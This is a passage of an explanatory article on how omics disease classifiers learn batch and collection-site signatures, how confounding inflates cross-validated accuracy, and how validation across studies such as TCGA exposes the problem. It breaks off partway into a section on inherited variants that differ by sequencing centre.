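# Omics classifiers that learn batch signatures, and how validation across studies exposes them

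## Omics classifiers, batches and shortcuts

An omics classifier is a program that sorts biological samples into categories, such as cancer and no cancer, using thousands of molecular measurements of each sample. These may measure gene activity, chemical marks on DNA (methylation), protein levels in blood, or the microbes in stool. Researchers build such classifiers to diagnose disease, predict its course and choose treatments. Samples from different hospitals, laboratories or processing runs also differ in ways unrelated to the disease. A recurring problem is that a classifier can learn those differences and score well while learning little about the disease.

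### From a table to a score

The measurements from one sample make up its omics profile. Stack the profiles of a whole study and the result is a table with one row per sample and one column per measurement, or feature. Here is an invented one:

| Sample | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | ... | Gene 20,000 | Hospital | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 001 | 7.2 | 0.4 | ... | 5.1 | A | case |
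| 002 | 6.8 | 0.9 | ... | 5.3 | A | case |
| 003 | 7.9 | 0.5 | ... | 4.2 | B | control |

Real tables have far more columns than rows, commonly thousands of columns and a few hundred rows. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* (Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues, 2023) gives the possible number of columns as anywhere from several dozen to millions. Methylation studies typically have tens of thousands of columns and 100 samples or fewer, according to *Navigating the pitfalls of applying machine learning in genomics* (Whalen, Schreiber and Noble, 2022).

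During training, the classifier receives the features and label of each row and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. It then gives each new row a score, such as 0.83, and the user calls any row that scores above a chosen threshold a case. The classifier isn't given the hospital column, but the other columns often contain enough information to infer the hospital.

When a dataset has far more columns than rows, a flexible classifier can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so its success on the training data is little evidence that it will work on new samples. Researchers therefore hold back some samples as test data. Cross-validation repeats this with different samples held back, so that every sample is used for both training and testing. With 200 samples split into five parts, or folds, the classifier trains on 160 and predicts the other 40, then starts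 again with a different 40 held back, until every sample has been tested once. In random-split cross-validation, samples are assigned to folds purely at random.

Training and test data have to be kept strictly separate. Even rescaling the whole table before splitting it lets information about the test samples into training. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, Ellis and Patel studied such leaks using blood proteins and 607 diseases in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found that the leaks raised average performance by 5% to 30%.

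The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of test samples that the classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is much bigger than the other. With 90 controls and 10 cases, a classifier that labels every sample "control" has an accuracy of 90% but detects no cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares labelled correctly in each class. For this classifier, those shares are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier that correctly labels 8 of the 10 cases and 63 of the 90 controls has a lower accuracy (71%) but a higher balanced accuracy (75%).

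Guessing among three classes gives a balanced accuracy of about 33%, whatever the class sizes. This matters when predicting the batch, since batches seldom have equal sizes. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) tested whether a model's internal features could tell which of three image collections a mammogram came from, and reported balanced accuracy for this reason.

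Both measures depend on the threshold the user sets, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Suppose two cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three controls score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The case scores higher in five of the six case-control pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score controls higher than cases.

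### Batches and confounding

A batch is a group of samples collected or processed together, such as those from one hospital, plate, sequencing run or study. In *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016) distinguish a batch from a batch effect, which is a systematic difference between batches that does not come from the biology of interest. A batch signature is slightly broader, covering any pattern of measurements that identifies a batch, whatever causes that pattern.

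Yu, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies*, trace much of the difference between batches to an assumption about instruments. Researchers want the concentration of a molecule, C, but the instrument returns an intensity, I. They assume a fixed relation, I = f(C), but f shifts with the conditions of the experiment. Blood may wait longer, or at another temperature, before a technician spins it. Tubes contain different anticoagulants, freezers thaw, reagent lots change, people pipette differently, and mass spectrometers drift over time. The software that turns raw signals into a table adds more differences. According to *Revisiting batch effect correction*, two portions of the same blood can give substantially different profiles in separate batches.

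Standardizing equipment doesn't guarantee that batch effects disappear. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), three batches of brain scans from one Peking site came from identical scanners with identical settings, yet the third still differed from the other two.

Part of a batch signature can also be real biology. One hospital may treat older or sicker patients than another, or serve people with a different diet or ancestry. No laboratory protocol will remove these differences, and it isn't obvious that researchers should want to remove them.

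A batch effect can cause errors even after a classifier has been trained, by shifting the measurements it uses. Yu and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which a change in the solution for extracting RNA shifted a gene-based risk score. The shift put 162 patients in the wrong category, and 28 of them received incorrect or unnecessary chemotherapy. Confounding causes a different problem, which begins during training.

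Confounding, in the sense that matters here, is an association between batch and label. A two-by-two table is enough to see it:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 90 | 10 |
| Controls | 10 | 90 |

A rule based only on whether a person came from hospital A would label 180 of these 200 people correctly. If each hospital had supplied 50 cases and 50 controls, the same rule would be right only half the time. If all the cases had come from A and all the controls from B, no analysis of the table could separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the hospital. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* refers to several such clinical studies, in which batch and biology coincided perfectly. The classifiers reached high accuracy in training, but researchers later abandoned the data as useless.

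Whalen and colleagues stress that cross-validation does not protect against this. A random split puts patients from both hospitals into the training and test data in the same lopsided mix, so the hospital is equally predictive in both. One of their examples involves a biological confounder rather than a laboratory fault. A genetic predictor of autism looked successful at first, but the results mostly failed to reproduce once other researchers accounted for population structure. The genetic variants seemed to indicate shared ancestry more than autism.

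Study design offers the best protection against batch signatures. Rahnenführer and colleagues recommend assigning samples to laboratory batches at random, so that cases and controls share plates and runs. This keeps laboratory effects from differing systematically between cases and controls, but it can't remove differences introduced earlier, for example if one hospital drew all the cases' blood and another drew all the controls'.

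### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers call reliance on such a clue shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. Location and shape both separate these images, so nothing in them indicates that shape is the intended criterion. The network learns to use location. It does well on test images with the same arrangement but drops to guessing when location no longer goes with shape.

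They also describe a medical case that closely resembles the omics problem. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did well at the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions on that and how common pneumonia was there.

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call an association between the label and an irrelevant feature a spurious correlation, and speak of a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on one. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (water birds do tend to appear in front of water), while others arise from how people gathered the data, as when one hospital contributed most of the cases. For a clinical classifier, the practical definition of a shortcut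 is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier will be used, so whether a feature is a shortcut depends partly on the place of use.

A classifier may learn to recognise the hospital rather than the disease when the data contain signals of both. The reasons Steinmann and colleagues give include that training tends to favour whichever rule is easier to learn, and that models rely on a spurious feature when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. Omics data are vulnerable to the second problem because a batch can shift a great many features at once. Suppose hospital A's values for every gene lie 0.2 standard deviations above hospital B's. Any single gene would identify the hospital correctly about 54% of the time. Averaging 1,000 such genes would raise this to more than 99.9% if they varied independently. Real genes vary together, so the actual gain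 is smaller, but weak shifts still add up to a strong signal, which may be easier to learn than that of a disease that changes a few dozen genes.

A batch signature in a gene-expression table is harder to spot than a ruler beside a skin lesion. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, took images of the same 130 moles and melanomas and digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers. Without a bar, a commercially approved neural network correctly cleared 87.9% of the harmless moles. With four of the six bars, it cleared between 0% and 43.9%. The lesions were the same in every set, so the bar must have caused the change. Anyone who looks at the picture can see the bar and crop it out, but a gene-expression table has no such visible mark. Whalen and colleagues write that genomic data in general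 lack the easily interpretable cues that sometimes reveal a confounder in images.

### Readable, used, harmful

Papers on this subject often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that the batch can be predicted from the profiles, that the disease classifier uses the batch signal, and that the classifier fails in other studies because of it.

When batch and disease are confounded, a model that recognises real disease will also predict the hospital better than chance, so a test of whether the batch can be read from the features has to hold disease constant. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* reports 100% accuracy in distinguishing a Peking batch from a second site, both among healthy controls only and among patients only. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) write the condition as I(E; A | Y) > 0, meaning that the features E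 still carry information about an attribute A, such as the site, after accounting for the label Y. They treat this as the mark of a shortcut, but on its own it shows only that the attribute can be read from the features.

The clearest evidence for separating the first two claims comes from medical images. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained models to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and varied how strongly each model encoded the patient's age. They compared models from which age could be predicted equally well, with a typical error of about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life when the training data had no age gap between sick and healthy patients, and by 47% when the researchers had built in a gap of about 11 years. How accurately an attribute can be predicted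 from a model is therefore a poor guide to how the model uses it.

A second case from Brown and colleagues concerns acne, which is strongly related to age. Their skin model encoded age well and performed unevenly across ages, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not reliably change the unevenness. They conclude that a shortcut was probably not the cause. However, the correlation of −0.177 (p = 0.07) was not far from the −0.224 (p = 0.016) that they count as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the acne result does not seem strong enough to rule one out.

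A model can also use a shortcut without causing harm. The pneumonia model's shortcut worked at its own hospitals as long as pneumonia rates there stayed the same, but became harmful when the model was used at a new hospital.

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) describes an extreme case of this harm in an experiment on microscope images of tissue. The researchers built training sets in which tissue class was increasingly correlated with source site. When the two coincided completely, the test AUC of the standard models fell to nearly zero, which is much worse than guessing. This would be expected if the classifiers had learned the site and the test data reversed the pairing of site and class. The researchers' own method stayed nearly perfect on one of the two image collections under the same conditions, so even complete confounding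 in the training data did not determine what a classifier would learn.

A fall in performance at a new site doesn't prove that batch effects caused it. Whalen and colleagues cite models of protein-DNA binding whose AUC differed by up to 0.4 between test-tube data and data from living cells. The two kinds of experiment measure somewhat different things, so performance would probably drop even for a model that used no shortcut.

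The first step, before training anything on the disease, is to count cases and controls in each batch and check how well the profiles predict the batch within each class. The next is to choose a validation split that matches the intended use. For a test meant for new hospitals, this means keeping whole hospitals out of training. The trained classifier can then be tested for reliance on the batch signature. Remedies such as batch correction, which adjusts the measurements to remove differences between batches, come last, because without a split that exposes the error there is no way to tell whether a remedy has fixed it.

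## How confounding with batch inflates measured accuracy

The rule that performed so well in the two-hospital table used the hospital directly. A classifier has to infer the hospital from the profiles, so its gain from confounding depends on both how well the batch can be inferred and how strongly batch and label are associated. A short calculation combines the two.

### An invented dataset with no disease signal

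Suppose 100 cases and 100 controls come from two batches, A and B, and each profile has 100 features. The features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. None is related to the disease, but every feature averages 0.3 higher in batch A than in batch B.

With a threshold halfway between the two batch averages, a single feature identifies the batch correctly only 56% of the time. If the classifier adds up all 100 features, the gap between the averages grows to 100 × 0.3 = 30, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √100 = 10, because independent variations partly cancel. The averages are then 3 standard deviations apart, and the sum identifies the batch correctly 93.3% of the time.

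Now let 90 of the cases come from A and 90 of the controls from B. A classifier that trains on the disease label will find the features somewhat higher in cases than in controls, by 0.24 on average, so it will add them up and call the high sums cases. In effect it predicts the batch. It gets a sample's label right if the sample's batch matches its label and the classifier recognises the batch, or if the sample is one of the 10% of exceptions and the classifier mistakes the batch:

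0.9 × 0.933 + 0.1 × 0.067 = 0.847

That is about 85% accuracy from features that contain no information about the disease. Random-split cross-validation would report something close to this, because random folds preserve the 90/10 mix. (The exact figure would be nearer 82%, since a classifier has to estimate how much weight to give each feature, and 160 training samples make those estimates noisy.)

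In a new hospital with equal numbers of cases and controls, the classifier's accuracy is 50%, but its errors may fall mostly on one group. If the new hospital's measurements resemble those of batch A, the classifier will label 93% of cases and 93% of controls as "case", so it will look accurate if only the cases are checked.

More generally, let *c* be the share of samples whose batch matches their label, and *a* the accuracy with which the profiles reveal the batch. The measured accuracy is then *ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*). With *a* at 93.3%, different levels of confounding give these results:

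| Cases from A, and controls from B | Accuracy in random-split cross-validation | Accuracy in a new hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 50% |
| 100% | 93% | 50% |

The batch is just as easy to recognise in the 50% row as in the others, so a batch effect without confounding doesn't inflate accuracy.

With 1,000 such features, *a* would be almost 1, so the measured accuracy would be about *c*, or 90% in the 90/10 dataset. When a real omics table has a strong batch signature, the accuracy of predicting the label from batch alone is therefore a useful baseline. A classifier that does no better than this baseline provides little evidence that it has learned anything about the disease.

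*Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, a study of a cancer blood test, tested how well models could predict cancer from one background fact about each sample, without any DNA data. Under ordinary cross-validation, the model given only the institution that supplied the sample had an AUC of 0.87 and identified 74% of the cancers at 85% specificity. The AUC was 0.72 for processing batch, 0.71 for age and 0.69 for processing date. When the researchers chose folds that controlled for each factor, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, though the estimate for institution was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.74.

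### Simulated batches in real gene-expression data

The invented dataset is simpler than real ones. Real genes vary together, researchers select genes and tune settings before they settle on a classifier, and there is usually some disease signal alongside the batch effect. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, included these complications in their simulations and compared the error estimated by cross-validation with the error on independent data.

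The researchers started with gene-expression profiles from PETACC-3, a clinical trial of chemotherapy for colon cancer. They drew samples at random and split them into two equal groups, representing, for example, control and treated. In the "null" datasets, the groups differed only by chance. In the others, the researchers changed the expression of some genes in one group to create a real difference.

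Next they assigned the training samples to two simulated batches and gave many of the genes a batch effect. This is realistic, since earlier work they cite found that 32.1% to 99.5% of the variables in various datasets were associated with batch. Confounding between batch and group had four levels: none (each group split evenly between the batches), intermediate, strong and full (each group in its own batch). For comparison, they simulated training data without any batch effect. They generated ten replicate datasets for each setting.

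The researchers trained four common types of classifier on these data. Random forests take a majority vote of decision trees (500 here). Support vector machines find the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the groups. K-nearest-neighbour classifiers take a majority vote of the most similar training samples, and logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features. The researchers selected genes with either the Wilcoxon test, which ranks genes by how well each one separates the groups on its own, or the lasso, a form of regression that fits all genes together and drops those with a weight of zero.

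They estimated the error by nested cross-validation, which keeps the choice of genes and settings from contaminating the test:

1. An outer loop holds back one fold of the samples for testing.
2. An inner loop runs a separate cross-validation on the remaining samples, to compare different numbers of genes and different settings.
3. A new classifier, trained on all the remaining samples with the best combination, predicts the held-back fold.
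4. The procedure repeats until every fold has served as the test fold, and the average error is the internal estimate.

Soneson and colleagues then trained a final classifier on the whole training set and applied it to independent samples, half from each group and with no batch effect. They treat its error on these samples, called the external error, as the true error.

In the null datasets, the external error stayed close to 50% at every level of confounding, as it should when there is nothing to learn. The internal error, estimated by nested cross-validation, was also about 50% without confounding, though it varied more between datasets. It fell as confounding increased and reached 0 with full confounding, even though the cross-validation was done properly and the classifiers performed no better than chance on external data. All four kinds of classifier behaved similarly.

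This apparent success came from selecting batch-affected genes. Without confounding, neither selection method chose many of them. As batch and group coincided more, more of these genes entered the final classifier, and their share rose fastest with the Wilcoxon test. Soneson and colleagues suggest that this is because the Wilcoxon test gives similar ranks to genes that vary together and so picks whole groups of batch-affected genes, whereas the lasso tends to choose relatively uncorrelated genes.

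Cross-validation was more robust to confounding when the groups truly differed. With no confounding or an intermediate level, its accuracy estimates had no discernible bias, and the lasso mostly selected genes that truly differed between the groups. The Wilcoxon test still selected many batch-affected genes, which made its classifiers perform worse. At higher levels of confounding, classifiers again did well in cross-validation and poorly on the independent samples, especially classifiers that used the Wilcoxon test. The level of confounding at which cross-validation becomes misleading therefore depends on the strength of the disease signal, which researchers usually don't know in advance.

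The external samples in this simulation were easier to classify than samples from a real new hospital would be, because they had no batch effect of their own. The external error therefore includes the error from learning the wrong genes but not the added error from shifted measurements. That added error may be modest. Soneson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers worked relatively well across batches as long as batch and outcome were not heavily confounded.

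### Correcting the batches first

Soneson and colleagues tried to remove the batch effect before training. They chose ComBat, a widely used method that estimates a shift and a scale for each gene in each batch and adjusts the values accordingly. They applied it to the whole training set before cross-validation, as researchers often do, and included each sample's group label so that the adjustment would preserve differences between the groups.

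Setting ComBat to preserve group differences did not remove the bias in the null datasets with intermediate or strong confounding. The internal error was still lower than the external error. According to the paper, this is because ComBat then also preserves the part of the batch effect that is correlated with the group.

Leftover batch signal may not be the whole explanation. About half of the genes that the classifiers selected after the correction had never had a batch effect, so it can't be why those genes were chosen. Errors in the correction seem a likely cause. To separate group from batch, a correction has to compare cases with controls inside each batch. In the 90/10 dataset above, that means relying on ten controls in batch A and ten cases in batch B. The chance error in the estimated difference between cases and controls is then about 0.24 standard deviations per gene, compared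 with 0.14 if each batch held 50 of each. The correction introduces this error into all 200 samples. Every fold then contains the same spurious difference between cases and controls, so a classifier that learns it scores higher in cross-validation.

When group and batch were identical (full confounding), the bias changed direction. ComBat could no longer take the group into account, so it made the average of each gene equal in the two batches, and therefore in the two groups. The cross-validated error was then often well above 50%, although the classifiers did no worse than chance on independent samples.

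This happens because the correction used all the samples, including those that cross-validation later held back. Suppose each group has 100 samples, 80 in the training folds and 20 in the test fold. If a gene is by chance 0.1 higher in group 2 among the training samples, it must be 0.4 lower in group 2 among the test samples, because the correction made the two groups' overall averages equal. The classifier learns that high values mean group 2, but the test fold has the opposite pattern. An error rate far above 50% after batch correction is therefore a warning that batch and label may coincide.

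ComBat was more useful when there was a real signal and not too much confounding. The classifiers made fewer errors on independent samples, and more of the selected genes truly differed between the groups. The bias in cross-validation was negligible, but it had also been negligible at these levels of confounding without correction, so ComBat improved the classifiers without making the estimates more trustworthy. With heavy confounding, the estimates remained badly biased. With full confounding, they were again too pessimistic, because the correction could not remove the difference between the batches without also removing the real difference between the groups.

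### The same tumours measured twice

Soneson and colleagues had to simulate their batch effects, but Qin, Huang and Begg (2016), in *Cautionary note on using cross-validation for molecular classification*, used effects that had arisen in a laboratory. Their group at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had measured microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) in the same tumours twice, once with careful handling and once without. The samples were 96 endometrial and 96 ovarian tumours collected between 2000 and 2012 (*A pair of datasets for microRNA expression profiling*).

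For the careful version, one technician processed all 192 arrays (the glass-mounted chips that measure the microRNAs) in a single run. The researchers assigned tumours to arrays at random, with equal numbers of the two cancers in each row and column of the slides. For the other version, two technicians processed the tumours in several batches, in the order the hospital had collected them, to imitate common practice.

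Subtracting a tumour's careful measurement from its careless one gives an estimate of how handling affected that array. The researchers could then add any array's handling effect to any tumour's careful measurement, which they call virtual rehybridization. This let them create datasets from real tumours and real handling effects while controlling how evenly the two were paired.

Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error when handling was confounded with tumour type. When the researchers assigned arrays evenly to the two tumour types, the estimate was unbiased. Normalization, which puts all arrays on a common scale without using batch information, did not remove the bias and could make it worse, depending on the size of the handling effects.

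In a follow-up, *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification*, Huang et al. (2018) used the same arrays to measure how much the handling damaged the classifiers themselves. They built training sets of 64 tumours of each type, giving the endometrial tumours 90% of one technician's arrays and 10% of the other's. They also halved the differences between the two cancers to make the task as hard as a typical classification problem. The table shows the median error on separate tumours without handling effects. PAM assigns a sample to the class whose average profile it most resembles.

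| Handling effects in the training data | PAM | PAM, median normalization | Lasso | Lasso, median normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.3% | – | 17.2% | – |
| Confounded | 25.0% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 20.3% |
| Confounded, with half the arrays shifted further | 48.4% | 20.3% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Confounded, with batches rescaled | 26.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% | 19.5% |

The original handling effects lowered PAM's accuracy by about five percentage points but did not lower the lasso's. This agrees with the simulation by Soneson and colleagues, in which the lasso was also less likely to select batch-affected genes. Adding a constant to half the arrays reduced PAM's accuracy almost to chance. Median normalization fully restored it, because shifting all arrays to the same median cancels any added constant. Normalization slightly reduced the lasso's accuracy except when the researchers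 had added such a constant.

Huang et al. tried three kinds of normalization, and cross-validation underestimated the error after each one. As with ComBat, an adjustment could improve a classifier without making its cross-validated accuracy reliable. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* therefore recommends testing on new batches rather than pooling all batches and splitting them at random.

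The New York group attributes the optimistic bias to normalization itself, which they think compresses the variation in the training data too much. This might explain why normalization sometimes made the bias worse, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause, because balanced assignment was enough to make cross-validation unbiased. A simpler explanation is that normalization adjusts each array as a whole and leaves behind shifts in individual microRNAs, which still correlate with tumour type in every fold.

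Handling effects in the test samples can also distort validation on separate data. Wu, Huang and Qin (2021), in *Making External Validation Valid for Molecular Classifier Development*, trained a classifier on the first 128 carelessly handled tumours and tested it on the last 64. When they normalized the test tumours among themselves, the error was 39.1%, compared with 28.1% on careful measurements of the same 64 tumours. When they instead adjusted each test tumour to a reference saved from the training data, which they call frozen normalization, the errors fell to 29.7% and 26.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that some useful classifiers may have failed external validation because of how researchers normalized the test data. Many of the published validation studies they examined did not report their normalization method.

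## Reading the collection site from tumour profiles in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Researchers who download a public dataset could not control how its batches were formed, so checking the data before training is even more important. They can count the samples of each label at every site, then try to predict the site from the features. In the formula for measured accuracy, the count roughly indicates *c* (how closely site and label match), and the success of the prediction roughly indicates *a* (how well the profiles reveal the site).

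The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a good place to test whether a classifier can identify the collection site from a tumour's profile. It is a US collection of molecular profiles from more than 10,000 tumours of 33 cancer types, and researchers train many cancer classifiers on it.

### What a barcode records

Every TCGA sample has a barcode that traces its route from hospital to laboratory. Genomic Data Commons' *TCGA Barcode*, the official guide, takes apart the example TCGA-02-0001-01C-01D-0182-01:

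| Part | Field | Meaning in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02 | Tissue source site | Brain tumours (glioblastoma) from the MD Anderson cancer center |
| 0001 | Participant | First patient from that source |
| 01C | Sample and vial | Solid tumour, third vial |
| 01D | Portion and analyte | First portion, DNA |
| 0182 | Plate | 182nd plate |
| 01 | Centre | The Broad Institute, which receives the sample for analysis |

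Each tissue source site (TSS) code identifies a combination of institution and study. Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection*, counted 672 codes among 8,374 tumours, and each code contributed only one cancer type. One institution can have several codes. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) lists Asterand as a source of breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach tumours.

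Other technical variables also follow cancer type. In the batch list of the Genomic Data Commons, each early processing batch contains either glioblastomas or ovarian tumours. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* (Molania, Foroutan and colleagues, 2022) reports that all the RNA profiles of uveal melanoma came from one plate, as did those of one kind of kidney cancer. For microRNA, laboratories used only one RNA isolation protocol per cancer type (*miRNA gene mutations commonly disrupt the proper functioning of miRNA genes*).

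Cramér's V measures how strongly site and label are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It equals √(χ²/(*n*(*k* − 1))), where χ² is the chi-squared statistic of the site-by-label table, *n* is the number of samples, and *k* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For site code and cancer type in these tumours, V is exactly 1. Such a complete association also makes batch correction risky, as the retracted classifiers of cancer type from tumour microbes illustrate.

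It also means that predicting the site across all of TCGA is largely predicting the cancer type. With 672 codes, random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.15%. A model that identifies the cancer type perfectly and then guesses among that type's codes reaches 33/672, or 4.9%, which is 33 times as high. The AUC is even more misleading. Suppose a cancer type makes up 3% of the tumours, and a model that can't distinguish between its sites gives all of them the same high score for one site. When tumours from that site are compared with tumours from other sites, the model ranks about 97% of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so the AUC is about 0.98.

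The overlap between collection site and cancer type can also make models seem to rely on site more than they do. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) examined models that predict from tumour images how many mutations a tumour has. Their AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 overall but only 0.60 to 0.69 when comparing patients from the same site. Patients from the same site also have the same cancer type, so the drop includes whatever the models had gained by recognising the type, as well as any reliance on site.

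A useful test of site prediction therefore stays within one cancer type. If the final classifier will predict something else, such as subtype, the test should also stay within one subtype. Random splits are appropriate here because a model can't learn to predict a site that is missing from its training data. Sites with only a few tumours have to be left out. Shuffling the site codes among the tumours and repeating the procedure gives a baseline for the balanced accuracy. If all of a site's tumours were on one plate, a model that predicts the site may have learned plate effects. The shortcut exists whether the signal comes from the site or the plate, but the remedy may differ.

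Labels that vary within a site, such as tumour versus normal tissue, allow a more direct comparison. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) checked the direction of gene differences between tumour and normal tissue within sites, which cannot be done for cancer type.

### Few direct tests on molecular profiles

Howard and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neural network can identify the source site of TCGA tumours from microscope images, but published tests on molecular profiles seem to be scarce. Dawood, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest one as a side analysis in *Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology*. They took the activity of 5,676 genes in 1,082 breast tumours and used an algorithm to find 200 groups of genes whose activity varies together. They then described each tumour by whether each group was on or off.

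To check for batch effects, Dawood and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine and an XGBoost model to predict the source site from the 200 values. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation and took a high average AUC as the sign of a batch signature. They conclude that the gene groups did not predict the site to a high degree, but they report the scores only in the supplement.

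That result is reassuring about the gene groups but is much weaker evidence about the full profiles, because a small shift in a gene's activity will often leave its group's on/off value unchanged. The same test on the 5,676 genes could give a different result.

Molania and colleagues used a version of the TCGA breast data with 1,180 assays spanning 40 sites, 38 plates and five years. Samples from 2010 and 2011 were sequenced with one chemistry and later samples with another. The researchers combined the 400 genes most affected by the change into a score for each sample. In normalized data, this score clearly separated the two chemistries. It also split the samples within each chemistry into clusters that nobody has explained. This isn't a fair test of prediction, because the researchers chose the genes using the same samples they scored, but it suggests that ordinary breast cancer profiles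 contain a strong batch signature.

The rectal cancer data suggest how such a signature can remain after normalization. Samples from 2010 differed greatly from later ones in library size, the total number of RNA fragments counted. The standard methods divide every gene's count in a sample by a single factor, which works for genes whose counts rise in proportion to library size. But the raw counts of some genes, such as *ALKBH7*, had no relation to library size, so the division created one.

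However, Molania and colleagues found that the major known biological groups were well spread across plates in the breast, colon, rectal and lung adenocarcinoma data. Plate should therefore be of limited use as a shortcut for predicting subtypes in these cancers, even if it is easy to detect from the tumour profiles.

For other kinds of molecular data, the evidence is mostly about whether batches differ on average:

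- **Methylation.** *Integrating Clinical and Multiple Omics Data for Prognostic Assessment across Human Cancers* covered 14 cancer types and identified batch effects in four methylation datasets (breast, uterine, kidney and one type of lung cancer).
- **Proteins.** *Computational analysis reveals histotype-dependent molecular profile and actionable mutation effects across cancers* describes the removal of 21 batches, with 393 cases, before the analysis could start.
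- **Mutations.** Choi, Hong and Woo (2017), in *Pan-cancer analysis of systematic batch effects on somatic sequence variations*, found 999 tumour mutations whose frequency depended on batch, mostly on particular plates.
- **Bile-duct cancer.** *Identification of Prognostic Markers in Cholangiocarcinoma Using Altered DNA Methylation* reports no batch effects in methylation, gene expression or microRNA.

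Several such checks use the dispersion separability criterion (DSC), the spread between batches divided by the spread within them. *Integrating Colon Cancer Microarray Data* counts a batch effect as present if the DSC exceeds 0.5 and its p-value is below 0.05. The same dataset can fall above or below the 0.5 cutoff depending on where the DSC is measured. In TCGA colon cancer expression data, *PCA-Plus* gives a DSC of 0.6 for the principal component plot, which shows the main directions of variation, but 0.357 overall.

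A low DSC is also weak evidence that a classifier can't identify the batch. In the invented dataset with 100 features, each averaging 0.3 higher in batch A, the spread between batches is 1.5 and the spread within them is 10, so the DSC is about 0.15. That is far below the threshold, yet summing the features identifies the batch 93.3% of the time. Training a model to predict the batch is a better test.

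### Site and subtype in colorectal cancer

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MLHeatmap*, did the first half of the check for a real classification problem. Their software finds small sets of marker genes, and they tried it on 511 TCGA colorectal tumours of four molecular subtypes. The tumours had 28 different site codes.

They report a Cramér's V of 0.285 between site and subtype, which they call significant but modest. The test's 42 degrees of freedom imply that it used only the 15 sites with at least ten tumours, a total of 465 tumours. A table of that size would show a V of about 0.17 by chance, so "modest" seems fair. Site information would help a classifier predict the subtype only slightly.

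The researchers then compared how much of the variation in the 2,000 most variable genes was associated with site and with subtype. Site explained more of the first principal component, the direction in which the tumours differ most, and subtype explained more of the second. Lee and colleagues conclude that site did not dominate the subtype-related structure. Even if that is right, a classifier should easily find a site signal that outweighs subtype on the first component. Part of this signal could come from the library-size differences, which Molania and colleagues also found in colon cancer.

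A classifier that used all the genes left after filtering was 89.8% accurate in cross-validation. A panel of 13 genes had an AUC of 0.960 on held-out TCGA tumours, 0.917 in a microarray cohort of 500 tumours and 0.909 in a Korean cohort of 159. It's hard to say how much of this drop in AUC is due to collection site, because four of the 13 genes were missing from the microarray data and one from the Korean data. The subtype labels in both cohorts also came from a different program, which had agreed with the reference labels for 88.0% of the TCGA tumours it classified confidently. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the cross-validation with whole sites held out, which would have helped to separate these causes.

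### Inherited variants that differ by sequencing centre

Because cancer type and collection site are so closely linked, it helps to have a measurement that shouldn't differ between cancers. Rasnic, Brandes and colleagues (2019), in *Substantial batch effects in TCGA exome sequences undermine pan-cancer analysis*, used inherited DNA variants read from patients' blood. A few of these variants raise the risk of particular cancers, but the total number per person should be about the same whether someone has breast cancer or melanoma.

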